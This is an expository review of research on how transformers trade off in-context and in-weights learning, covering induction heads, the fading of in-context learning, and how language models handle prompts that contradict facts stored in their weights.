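The 2022 experiments had already shown some fading, but only when part of the training data had unhelpful contexts and could be answered only from memory. In the 2023 experiment, every context contained the answer, so copying alone would have been enough.

Deeper networks lost in-context learning at about the same rate as shallow ones, while wider networks, which use longer vectors, kept it for longer. Singh and colleagues also compared two datasets of 256,000 images each, one with 20 images of each of 12,800 characters and the other with 160 images of each of 1,600. In-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more slowly with more characters. A Zipf exponent of 1 greatly delayed the peak and made the decline gentler, while an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning altogether. When they replaced the images with token vectors from Llama models, grouped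 into 3,200 classes, in-context learning faded sooner.

Singh and colleagues hypothesise that networks give up in-context learning, even though it works, because attention never makes a perfect match. In the earlier example, 7 per cent of the induction head's attention went to the wrong positions. Even when the answer is correct, a small loss remains, and a memorised label could remove it. Later work by Singh and colleagues, in 2025, showed that the strategy that replaces in-context learning can be largely context-constrained in-weights learning.

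Penalising large weights (standard L2 regularisation) kept in-context learning from fading for as long as the researchers trained, but it left the network with little or no in-weights learning, and too strong a penalty brought the fading back. Stopping early was the only way they found to keep both kinds of learning. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) proposes another way. It reports that language models at first generalise to tokens they have never seen and then lose this ability. Making a model repeatedly forget some of what it had stored restored the ability at the expense of in-weights learning, but a temporary version of this forgetting preserved both. The resulting models used memory for common tokens and the context for rare or unseen ones.

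### When memory overtakes the context

Bryan Chan and colleagues explain both the rise and the decline with the two predictors from their mathematical model, g for memory and h for the context. The full model combines them:

f(x̃) = α(x̃) g(x) + (1 − α(x̃)) h(x̃)

Here x is the query and x̃ is the whole sequence, including the query. The number α(x̃) lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the Zipf exponent. When it is 1, the model uses only memory. Since α can differ between sequences, the same model can use memory for a common character and the context for a rare one.

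The best predictor for a sequence has the lower expected loss on new data. That loss can't be measured directly during training, but the loss on each fresh example gives an estimate of it, because the model makes its prediction before it is updated on the answer. Chan and colleagues prove that simple gradient methods can use these losses to learn a choice that is nearly as good, on average, as the best one in hindsight.

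Suppose there are ten possible labels, and a given character always has the same one. After N sightings, the counting formula for g gives the right label a probability of

(N + 0.5) / (N + 5)

Now suppose that the context contains eight labels, r of them right, that h pays equal attention to all eight, and that the small constant it adds for each possible label is ε = 0.001. The right label then gets a probability of

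0.001 + 0.99 × r/8

This doesn't depend on N, because h consults only the present context.

| Right labels among the eight | Probability from the context | Sighting at which memory overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | ahead from the start |
| 4 | 0.496 | 4th |
| 7 | 0.867 | 29th |
| 8 | 0.991 | 496th |

When the context has four correct labels, memory does worse than the context after three sightings (3.5/8, or 0.44) and better after four (4.5/9, or 0.50). A context with fewer wrong labels continues to do better than memory for many more sightings.

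Equal attention is a pessimistic assumption, because a trained network should favour the examples that resemble the query. If the inputs have length at most one, and the matrix A that measures resemblance has norm at most one, a matching example can receive up to e² (about 7.4) times as much attention as one that doesn't match. At that ratio, with four right labels, h gives a probability of about 0.873, and memory needs 31 sightings instead of four to overtake it. Sharper attention therefore prolongs in-context learning, which is consistent with Singh's hypothesis.

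The example also shows why skewed data can support both strategies. Suppose memory needs 29 sightings. With 12,800 characters and a Zipf exponent of 1, the most common character makes up about 10 per cent of draws and reaches 29 sightings after roughly 290 draws. The character at rank 1,000 takes about 290,000 draws. Between those two points, a network that uses the better strategy for each character will recall the common one from memory and look up the rare one in the context. If training continues for long enough, the network can recall the rare character too, and in-context learning fades.

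According to the theory, a model ends up relying on memory only if memory eventually becomes more accurate than using the context. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each label shown is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Memory can learn the usual label, which will disagree with the query's label 10 per cent of the time. Copying a label from the context fails when either the copied label or the query's label is wrong, but not both, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent, of the time. If the same error affects both labels, copying is always right, while memory still fails 10 per cent of the time. Stephanie Chan's changing labels were of this second kind, because they stayed the same within a sequence.

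To test the theory, the researchers trained small transformers on common and rare classes, with a useful context 90 per cent of the time. As baselines for the two predictors, they trained one network only with useful contexts and another only with useless ones, so that the second had to rely on memory. In-context learning usually faded when the memory baseline performed as well as the context baseline. In-context learning persisted when the researchers added so much noise to the inputs that the memory baseline never reached that level.

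On Omniglot, with 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones, in-context learning appeared only for the rare characters and later declined. Each rare character had appeared about 200 times after 100,000 training steps, but each common one had appeared that often after only about 200 steps. There was therefore almost no time when copying from the context would have been the better strategy for common characters.

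Some results don't fit the theory. With very noisy Omniglot images, the transformer lost its in-context learning even though the memory yardstick never did better than the context yardstick. When every context was useful and both strategies could be perfect, the case Singh and colleagues had studied, in-context learning survived millions of steps on artificial data but weakened on Omniglot. The theory doesn't predict the result in this case unless one knows which strategy is slightly better.

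The theory also assumes that the two predictors learn separately, whereas a transformer trains both abilities through one loss. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves that in a simple two-layer transformer, a memorised association weakens the gradient that reaches the in-context circuit. For example, if memory already gives the right token a probability of 0.99, better copying can reduce the loss only slightly. Early memorisation can therefore hinder in-context learning as well as outperform it.

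### Teaching a language model eight addresses

Bryan Chan and colleagues also tried to make a real language model rely more on memory. They fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on eight questions about where a person lives. Four used real names and cities, such as Kaitlyn and Kingston, and four used invented ones. The fine-tuned model learned all four real pairs but only two of the invented ones.

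The researchers then stated in the prompt that each person lived in "Kjheergg", an invented city, before asking the same question. The original model answered Kjheergg all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so only four times; it gave the city it had memorised twice, and a garbled name found in neither the prompt nor the fine-tuning data twice. In Kaitlyn's case, the probability of "Kingston" rose from almost zero before fine-tuning to 0.89 after it.

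This shows that a stored answer can override a contradictory statement in the prompt, but eight questions are a very small sample. The garbled names suggest that fine-tuning also damaged the model's ability to copy an unfamiliar string, which is different from preferring a memory. When the prompt named Toronto instead, the fine-tuned model nearly always followed it. The test questions had the same wording as the fine-tuning questions, which is when a stored answer is most likely to be recalled. So the experiment shows that in-weights learning can displace in-context learning in a language model, but not that long pretraining has this effect.

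### The cheaper strategy comes first

The accuracy that a strategy eventually reaches doesn't determine how soon a network learns it. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) separate the two questions in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, using an analogy from biology. Water fleas grow a protective helmet when they detect chemicals from a predator, and otherwise save the energy. This flexibility is useful when conditions vary and there are reliable cues to them. In a stable environment, evolution can instead make the trait permanent. Ku and colleagues compare in-context learning to the flexible response and in-weights learning to slow genetic change.

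They varied both conditions in a version of Omniglot in which each character has a label of 0 or 1. The context contains two labelled images, one of them showing the query's character. To make the environment less stable, the researchers let labels flip more often during training, and to make the cues less reliable, they put more wrong labels in the context. At the end they gave the network contexts whose labels conflicted with the current training labels, and computed

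S = E_w / (E_c + E_w)

where E_c is the network's error measured against the answer from the context and E_w its error against the answer from memory. A score near 1 means that the network follows the context.

Stable labels generally favoured memory, and reliable cues favoured use of the context, especially when labels changed often. Over a wide range of less stable conditions, the reliability of the cues mattered most. At the edge of that range, a character's label flipped about once every 40 training steps. The network had to label that character only about three times between flips, presumably too few for it to memorise each new label.

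When labels never flipped and cues were always right, the network still relied more on the context than on memory after 50,000 steps. Biologists would expect flexibility to disappear in such conditions, because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues infer that using context may take few resources in a transformer, or that memorising may be hard to learn. But Singh's longest runs were a thousand times longer, so the reliance on context might not have lasted.

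To see how the order of learning depends on the task, they also trained networks on sine waves. Each prompt has ten points from a wave, and the network must predict another point. If the wave changes slowly over training, the network can store an approximation of the current one. When the wave was moderately stable, networks relied on memory first and on the context later. On Omniglot with stable labels, the order was reversed.

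Ku and colleagues explain the difference by the cost of acquiring each strategy. They measure it as the prequential codelength, which is the sum of the losses that the network makes while it learns:

L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x_t; θ_{t−1})

The weights θ_{t−1} are the network's weights just before it learns from example t. A strategy that takes a long time to learn has a large total, even if it ends up perfect. Training in conditions that strongly favoured each strategy gave an estimate of its total. The total was lower for context on Omniglot and for memory on sine waves. In both cases, the networks had first learned the strategy with the lower total.

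These differences in difficulty make sense given what the network has to learn. Memorising Omniglot means learning each of 1,623 characters separately, while one matching procedure works for all of them. For sine waves, the network has to memorise only one curve, while using the context requires fitting a curve to the ten points within the forward pass, the harder kind of computation that von Oswald and Akyürek studied.

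The researchers tested this explanation by making the labels easier to memorise. They reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, with labels that rarely flipped and cues that were right 95 per cent of the time. The network now relied on memory first and switched to the context later. Each label still flipped about once every 2,000 steps, so the network occasionally had to correct what it had memorised. The step size also shrank during training, which would have slowed these corrections and may have contributed to the switch.

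*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports something similar in small models trained on invented tasks with demonstrations in their context. On operations on bits and strings, models trained with more demonstrations depended on them more. Conflicting demonstrations then pushed accuracy towards chance, as if the models had not stored the rule. This did not happen with arithmetic on remainders. The paper interprets these results as models learning to rely on the context when that is easier than learning the rule, so the effect of a longer context depends on the task.

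### People and transformers on the same task

To test whether people respond to the distribution of examples as transformers do, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, trained 530 people and many small transformers on equivalent tasks. Participants saw an image in the centre of a ring of seven images and seven digits, and had to choose a digit. The ring also contained a copy of the centre image, and the right digit was always three places clockwise from that copy. Participants were not told this rule, but they could discover it from the feedback or memorise the digit that went with each image.

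The researchers used new images to test for the rule, and familiar images with an unhelpful ring to test for memory. These were the percentages correct after training on evenly distributed images or on a very skewed distribution, where random guessing gives 10:

| Training data | Rule: people | Rule: transformers | Memory: people | Memory: transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even (Zipf exponent 0) | 85.7 | about 100 | 7.3 | about 10 |
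| Skewed (Zipf exponent 4) | 17.0 | about 10 | 97.4 | about 100 |

The change from one strategy to the other came near an exponent of 1 in both groups. The distribution had no detectable effect on people's training scores, which averaged about 86 per cent by the end, so two learners with the same score could have learned different strategies.

An exponent of 1 produced networks that learned both strategies well in the 2022 Omniglot experiment, but not here, where about half of the transformers trained at that exponent failed to master the task. There was little reason to expect the same best exponent, because the task was different and these networks had only two layers with one attention head each, compared with 12 layers in the earlier study.

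Mixing two distributions worked better. When the researchers drew half of the query images evenly and half from a skewed distribution with an exponent of 2, about 62 per cent of the transformers and 34 per cent of the people learned both strategies. The skewed half repeats a few images often enough for learners to memorise them, and the even half keeps supplying images for which the rule is more useful.

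The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied images before the repetitive ones did better on the rule than people who saw them in the reverse order, and equally well on memory. Transformers learned whichever strategy suited the first half of training, then lost it in the second half. People who have found the rule can apparently then memorise without forgetting it, while these networks needed both kinds of data throughout training.

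In another experiment, 40 people viewed a blurred screen through a small clear window that they moved with the mouse. Those trained on even data usually found the matching image in the ring and then moved to its digit, which resembles what an induction head does. However, the transformer links every image to its digit in parallel, while people made the link only for the image they needed. The resemblance is in the steps of the solution and is little evidence of how brains carry them out.

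### How far the results carry to large language models

Most of the networks in these experiments are tiny compared with a language model, and a prompt in ordinary prose rarely consists of items and labels. The evidence about repetition applies best to language models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million weights on web text and controlled how often pairs of tokens recurred within a passage. More repetition led to stronger induction heads, and none formed when only 30 per cent of passages contained a repeated pair.

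The shape of the overall frequency distribution mattered much less. In experiments with artificial text, induction heads formed when pairs recurred often enough and the first token predicted the second reliably enough. The distribution made a difference mainly when recurrence and reliability were both close to the minimum needed. This supports the role of burstiness in language models, but it makes a Zipfian distribution look less essential for in-context learning. The finding doesn't conflict with the 2022 result, in which the skew let both strategies coexist.

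Aoyama and colleagues also found that the number of training tokens before induction heads emerge depends on the batch size B (the number of passages in each update) and the passage length C:

N ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 passages of 1,024 tokens. For 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 820 million, still under 0.3 per cent of GPT-3's training data. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula also fitted existing models with up to 7 billion weights. Language models therefore learn to copy very early, as small networks often do.

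Transience is harder to find in large language models. Singh and colleagues did not test them, but suggested that the large vocabulary and skewed word frequencies of language might postpone the decline of in-context learning. Gao and Gao tested OLMo-2 7B, an open model with checkpoints released from many stages of training, and found that it could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint they tested. The harder ability to find a label by the class of its sentence appeared by 630 billion tokens and was only slightly weaker at 3.9 trillion. The version with 1 billion weights never acquired this ability.

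*From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested the same 7-billion-weight model on another in-context task. The model ranked the correct form first on 53 per cent of prompts after 3.9 trillion tokens. The released model, which had a further stage of training, did so on 69 per cent, so performance improved rather than declined. The improvement may not come from longer training itself, because the developers also changed the mixture of data for the last stage and averaged several models.

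In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo3 models with up to 32 billion weights through pre-training. On eight classification datasets with flipped labels, the models repeatedly switched between following the demonstrations and following the usual meanings of the labels, while their accuracy with ordinary labels stayed steady. On IMDB film reviews, larger models more often followed the demonstrations, while small ones kept to what they had memorised.

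The switches could be very large. In one test, the answers to the arithmetic problems in the prompt happened to run 1, 2, 3, and the model had to solve the next problem instead of continuing the series. The 32-billion-weight model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 82 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Both strategies use the context, so the result shows instability in how the model uses a prompt rather than a return to memory.

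Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. A single further training step hardly changed the answers, and averaging the weights of five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the problem without removing it. They suspect that general procedures compete with shallower ones for limited capacity, and that which ones prevail depends on the data in each stretch of training. All these stretches came from the same shuffled mixture, so if they are right, small differences in the data must be enough to change the outcome. They also report that they could make the model's behaviour more stable by deliberately selecting the pretraining data. This is more direct evidence that the data have an effect than a record of how the model changed over one training run.

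## How weights and context combine in one answer

Answering some prompts, such as *bread: pain, milk: lait, cheese:*, requires both the weights and the context. Tests that set memory against the context can't show how a network combines the two, so Fu and colleagues designed a task in which neither source is enough alone.

Each image shows an object in a room. Six features vary: the object's colour, shape and size, the colours of the background and the floor, and the orientation. The network receives a series of images with numbered labels and must label one more. Only one feature determines the labels in each sequence, and the network is not told which. Suppose the last image shows a green cube. The right answer is 1, the label for green, if the labels in the sequence depend on colour, and 3, the label for a cube, if they depend on shape.

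### Recognising the query and reading the context

Fu and colleagues divide the work into two components. The weights component recognises the features of the query, an ability that comes from training and doesn't depend on the examples. The context component infers from the examples which feature matters. In symbols,

P(y | x, s) = Σ P(y | v, m, e) · P(v | x) · P(e | s, m) · P(m | s)

where x is the query image, s the examples, v the query's feature values, e the feature that matters, and m the rule that assigns labels to values, such as 1 to green. The sum runs over all combinations of v, m and e. The first term is 1 if the combination produces the label y and 0 if it doesn't, P(v | x) is the weights component, and the last two terms are the context component.

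Suppose that the rule m is known, that the network recognises the cube's colour with a probability of 0.9, and that it infers that colour matters with a probability of 0.8. It then does both with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. (It could also reach the right label by luck, if it chose the wrong feature and that feature's value happened to have the same label.)

The product suggests one reason learning might stall. Early in training, the network can only guess which of the six features matters, so improving recognition from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the product only from about 0.08 to 0.15. Once the network infers the right feature 80 per cent of the time, the same improvement raises it from 0.40 to 0.72. Fu and colleagues explain the stall in much the same way. Until the network can use the examples, better recognition hardly reduces the loss, so training does little to improve it.

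To measure the components, they trained two linear probes on the network's activations. The feature probe predicted the six features of an image shown without preceding examples, and the other predicted which feature determined the labels in a sequence. When every sequence used the same rule for assigning labels, both probes and the network's answers became more accurate during training. When the rule changed at random from sequence to sequence, the network's accuracy plateaued for a long time before rising, and the feature probe did worse than before training. When the researchers varied the number of possible rules, the plateau was longer in cases where the feature probe was less accurate after 50 passes through the data.

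They then tried to shorten the plateau by improving recognition. A brief warm-up with a single fixed rule removed the initial plateau. Mixing fixed-rule and changing-rule sequences in equal parts worked even better, and a network trained this way for 20 passes matched one twice its size trained for 50 passes on changing rules alone. But fixed-rule sequences also give the network practice in inferring which feature matters, so these results don't prove that recognition was the obstacle. A further experiment gives more convincing evidence. Adding a loss that rewarded the network for encoding the six features sped up learning considerably, while a loss that rewarded it for identifying the relevant feature barely helped.

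The decomposition is a way of analysing the task and doesn't correspond to a physical division in the network. Fu and colleagues say so, and they looked for each component in whichever layer gave the best probe results. The context component also depends on the weights, since the network has to learn how to interpret examples. The weights component is not the same as in-weights learning, because a network that recognises green still needs the rule from the context to produce a label.

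### Separating the two in the architecture

In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the division into the network itself. They first examined ordinary transformers trained on Omniglot characters. The activations for the query clustered by character in networks that were good at in-weights learning, and separated by the label the context had given the character in networks that were good at in-context learning. Few networks showed both patterns clearly.

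Enlarging the image encoder, without changing the size of the vectors it passed to the transformer, greatly improved in-weights learning and nearly eliminated in-context learning. This seems to contradict Fu and colleagues, who found that better recognition helped networks learn from context. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Each Omniglot character kept the same label throughout training, so a network that recognised the character could answer without the context. In Fu and colleagues' task, a network that recognised a green cube still needed the context to determine whether colour or shape mattered.

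Chen and colleagues' own network, CoQE, encodes the examples and the query as separate vectors and takes their inner product. Suppose the query is the green cube and its vector is (1, 3), where 1 is the label for its colour and 3 is the label for its shape. If the examples produce the vector (1, 0), the inner product is 1, and if they produce (0, 1), it is 3. CoQE did well at both kinds of learning under training conditions in which ordinary transformers usually did well at only one. The experiments used artificial tasks with single-value answers, so they don't show whether the design would work for language.

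### Memory that needs a label in the context

In context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), the network can use a stored pairing of item and label only if the label appears in the context. Singh and colleagues found this strategy in a network that saw two labelled characters and then a query. During training, one of the two was always the same character as the query.

Suppose that training has always given character X the label 24 and character Y the label 25. Two tests with X as the query distinguish CIWL from in-context learning:

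| Labelled characters in the context | Answer from in-context learning | Answer from CIWL |
|---|---|---|
| Two other characters, labelled 24 and 31 | a guess, since X is absent | 24 |
| X labelled 25, Y labelled 24 | 25 | 24 |

In the top row the right label is present but wrongly paired, and in the bottom row the trained labels are swapped. A network that relied only on memory would also answer 24 in both rows, but this network's near-chance score on the ordinary in-weights test rules out that explanation.

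The network at first learned mainly to copy the label of the matching character. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it used both copying and CIWL, relying increasingly on CIWL. By the end of training, it gave the stored label 98.7 per cent of the time when that label was paired with the wrong character. When the trained labels were swapped, it still gave the stored label almost every time.

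### One circuit, two strategies

Both strategies use the same heads in the second layer. While the network copies, it uses an ordinary induction head, in which the first layer marks each label with the character before it. As CIWL takes over, the first-layer heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. The position of label 24 then carries information about 24 itself rather than about the character before it. Singh and colleagues believe that the first layer learns to turn each label into a typical representation of its character, which the second layer can match with the query as before, but they could not confirm this directly.

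They confirmed that the change takes place in the first layer. When they put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network, all but those from the very start of training behaved much as before. When they put the first layer from one stage of training into later versions, those versions behaved as the network had at the earlier stage.

The researchers also removed the first layer's contribution to different parts of the computation. Accuracy on the test with a wrongly paired label, where chance is 50 per cent, fell as follows:

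| Where the first layer's contribution was removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98.7 |
| Direct path to the output | 98.5 |
| Second-layer query vectors | 95.4 |
| Second-layer value vectors | 59.3 |
| Second-layer key vectors | 57.5 |

The keys determine which label the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies, so the first layer acts mainly on the labels and has little effect on the query. But a one-layer network can also learn CIWL. The two-layer network probably depends on its first layer because CIWL shares a circuit with in-context learning, which needs two layers.

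This sharing helps in-context learning to develop. When the researchers assigned labels at random in each sequence, so that only copying could work, a new network made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly if they gave it the second layer and output weights of a network that had finished ordinary training. Those weights might have helped only because that network had once learned to copy, so the researchers also tried weights from a network trained solely on wrongly paired labels, where copying was never a solution. These worked too, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training.

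The two strategies also compete, because they need the first-layer heads to attend to different positions. Once a network had fully learned CIWL, in-context learning failed to appear even on data that normally encourages it. Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model of both effects. If we replace its vectors with single numbers, the loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] · (1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

Here a stands for the first-layer behaviour that copying needs, d for the one that CIWL needs, and b and c for the parts they share. A part is fully learned when its value is 1. The constant μ is a small loss that copying can't remove, and α is the penalty for using a and d together.

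With μ and α both set to 0.1, as in the simulation, the loss is 1.1 when all four numbers are zero. Learning a, b and c reduces it to 0.1. Replacing a with d then reduces it to zero, and only the first layer has to change because b and c are already learned. In the full model, d is a longer vector than the others and takes longer to learn, so copying can appear first.

If μ is zero, copying also removes the whole loss, so switching cannot lower it further. The researchers tested this by using the same drawing for the query and its matching example in the context, so that copying no longer had to allow for differences in handwriting. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer transformer with feed-forward layers.

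### Three directions for context and one for memory

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* describes a simpler case, in which memory and context have separate circuits. It studies a two-layer transformer with one head in each layer, trained to complete pairs of tokens. Under idealised conditions, training can change the weights in only 28 independent directions, and in practice learning concentrates on four. Three of them build an induction head, and the fourth links a token directly to its usual partner. Removing the fourth left the network able to use the context but not its memory, and keeping only the fourth had the opposite effect. A network restricted to these four directions during training learned in almost the same way as an unrestricted one.

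The network learns the stored link first. Once memory is strong, the gradient that reaches the induction head shrinks by a factor of about

f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

where f_r is the proportion of queries that are rare tokens, which the network can't memorise, and f_v is the proportion of common tokens whose partner in the context is not the usual one. If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.2, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Memory already answers the other 72 per cent of queries. Burstiness works in the opposite direction. In a long context, showing the relevant pair twice doubles the gradient to the induction head.

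Singh's network learned to use the context first, and its memory strategy helped it do so. The simpler network learned in the opposite order, which makes sense because strengthening one direction improves every link it stores, whereas Singh's network had to learn the labels of 12,800 characters. The simpler network's memory also bypasses the induction head and shares no parts with it.

Sharing components also affects whether in-context circuits cooperate or compete. A transformer with three layers can form an induction head from any two of them. The two versions that use the first layer share a component and cooperate, while the version formed from the second and third layers competes with both.

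### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

For a language model, the closest equivalent to swapped labels is a prompt such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Early results on such conflicts varied widely. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models gave their stored answer about 47 per cent of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the context about 96 per cent of the time.

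Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes this gap to the quality of the evidence. Longpre's group replaced a name in an existing passage, so the other details still fitted the original answer, whereas Xie's group used fluent passages written to support the new one. But Jeripity Venkata argues that other contradictions in the literature arose because researchers had put models in different situations. The paper tests five models in three of these situations.

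The questions were mainly about films, books and other creative works. In one condition, a sentence contradicting the true answer came just before the question. In another, the model had already answered the question, and the user replied that a new source disagreed and gave the same sentence. In a third, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. These are the percentages of answers that followed the contradicting sentence:

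| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer: obscure facts | After the model's own answer: famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |

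Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. The first three could therefore recall their stored answers but used them mainly when prompted to.

Without any document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so the lone sentence often contradicted a mistake or a guess. This makes their near-perfect agreement with it less alarming. The effect of having already answered is also uncertain, because the second condition added the remark about a new source, which may itself have made the models less likely to agree.

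Instructing a model to use its stored knowledge doesn't always work so well. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions with a passage it was supposed to ignore. Its accuracy was 89.2 per cent when the passage agreed with its stored answer, 71.8 per cent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 per cent when the contradiction was plausible. One question was about what caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. If a model's stored answer is boulders thrown up by an impact, the pull of Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction and a dance party is an implausible one.

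GPT-5.2 may have had good reason to change its answer. Sun and colleagues took their questions from datasets in which each question has at least two acceptable answers, so a plausible contradiction had real support. This and their use of whole passages instead of single sentences may explain why GPT-5.5 resisted contradiction so much better in the other experiment. Sun and colleagues also found the opposite failure, in which models told to answer only from the passage did worse when it contradicted what they had stored. GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points when the contradiction was implausible. Conflict hardly affected performance when the task was only to extract a sentence.

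### What tips the balance

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on six kinds of fact, including capitals, authors and the sports that athletes play. When the context contradicted the stored answer, larger models were more likely to give the stored one, partly because they can recall more facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights could not name the author of any book in the test, even when the context did not conflict with the correct answer, so they had no stored answer to give.

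Experiments with flipped labels had generally shown the opposite trend, with larger models more likely to follow the context. The two findings are compatible because a prompt with flipped labels contains many consistent examples, which larger models are better at using, while a single false sentence about Poland gives them little to learn from.

Seventeen of the 31 models gave the stored answer noticeably more often for countries that are mentioned more in training text, probably because training had stored their capitals more firmly. Fouilhé and colleagues had to estimate how often each country is mentioned from general collections of text. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Training on 36 trillion tokens may have been enough to store even rare facts well, or the frequency estimates may not match these two models' training data.

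Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect either. It made Qwen3 models rely on memory less, by 12.7 percentage points on average, but made the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models rely on it more, by 20.9 points. The wording of the question mattered more than any of these factors. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question-and-answer format with a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the rate of stored answers by 95 points, although the false statement stayed the same.

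A coherent passage supporting the false claim made every model follow the context more often. Irrelevant text had far less predictable effects. Putting about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the context from 29 to 93 per cent, but lowered it by as much as 38.8 percentage points in a Ministral-3 model. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the preference for memory or context is not a stable property of a model. A result from one prompt format therefore can't establish which source a model relies on in general.

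The kind of fact matters too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are less likely to adopt an answer from the context when the fact changes over time or is open to dispute, and that this predicts their behaviour better than the fact's popularity does. This is awkward because changeable facts are often the ones for which a user supplies a newer document. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to an entry in the database Wikidata and found that only popularity mattered. However, the questions in that study were mostly about stable facts, and the edits could concern any part of the entry.

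### How a model represents the authority of a claim

How confidently a prompt states a claim also affects whether a model follows it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, compared prompts stating that grass is "definitely purple" with prompts calling this an "unverified rumor". On colour questions like this, Qwen2.5-7B followed the context 90 per cent of the time with the first wording and 14 per cent with the second.

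To find out how the wording has this effect, they first used prompts in which the context agreed with what the model knew. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for rumours from the average for confident claims:

d = μ_H − μ_L

The result is a direction that represents authority. They then took pairs of prompts with a false claim and exchanged only the part of the activations that lay along this direction, across eight layers. The difference in how often the model followed the two versions shrank by 68 per cent in Qwen, 56 per cent in a Llama model and 30 per cent in an OLMo model. Exchanging activations along random directions had almost no effect. (A complete exchange of behaviour would score 200 per cent on this measure, because it would reverse the difference instead of just removing it.)

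The direction therefore contributes to the model's choice, but it isn't a general switch between memory and context. A direction learned from questions about colours closed 9 per cent of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57 per cent for a direction learned from those questions themselves. In tests on countries and US states, the researchers could detect authority almost perfectly from the activations, yet changing it at any single layer barely affected the answers.

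### The same heads can serve either source

*Invariant Learning Dynamics* could assign memory and context to separate directions, and some researchers hoped to find a similar division in language models. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified "memory heads" and "context heads" in the later layers and controlled a model's answers by removing one kind or the other. The paper acknowledged that these heads might also have other functions.

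Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that an attention head's role can depend on the prompt. They ranked the heads of Gemma-2B by their effect when a single sentence contradicted a capital city stored in the model's weights, then tested the top four with a coherent passage in place of the sentence. Two of the four had the opposite effect with the passage. Switching off one of these two raised the probability of the context's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

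Interventions on several heads also interfered with one another. With a coherent passage in the prompt, the original model gave the stored answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. This resembles Singh's small network, where the same second-layer heads served either strategy depending on what the first layer sent them. The change in that network came from training, whereas the heads in Gemma changed roles between prompts with the same weights.

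Making a model copy also seems easier than making it remember. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, subtracted a model's average activations for relevant contexts from those for irrelevant ones. Adding a multiple of the difference at selected positions made three models with 1 or 2 billion weights ignore a false statement, and subtracting a multiple made them copy an irrelevant word. Restoring recall took a multiple of 30, while copying took 3. Restoring recall also worked only at the position of the false answer and could make the model's text less fluent, while copying could be triggered from several positions.

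### Familiar names help with reading

All these experiments make the two sources disagree, so they exaggerate how much the sources conflict. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether stored knowledge helps a model when the answer has to come from a document. They wrote 12 questions about the introduction of each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the order of events and the arithmetic consistent so that the questions required the same reasoning as before.

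All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the reasoning questions when the invented details changed the answer. The largest drop was 15.7 percentage points, for an OLMo-3 model on questions that required inference rather than arithmetic or reasoning about dates. When the models failed on an invented version, they rarely gave the original answer, which suggests that they had not been answering the original questions from memory without reading the document.

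Familiarity therefore seems to help models understand the document itself. In Fu and colleagues' terms, a well-known name may give the weights component more to recognise, which makes the text about it easier to follow. An invented name might also be harder to track simply because it is unusual, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

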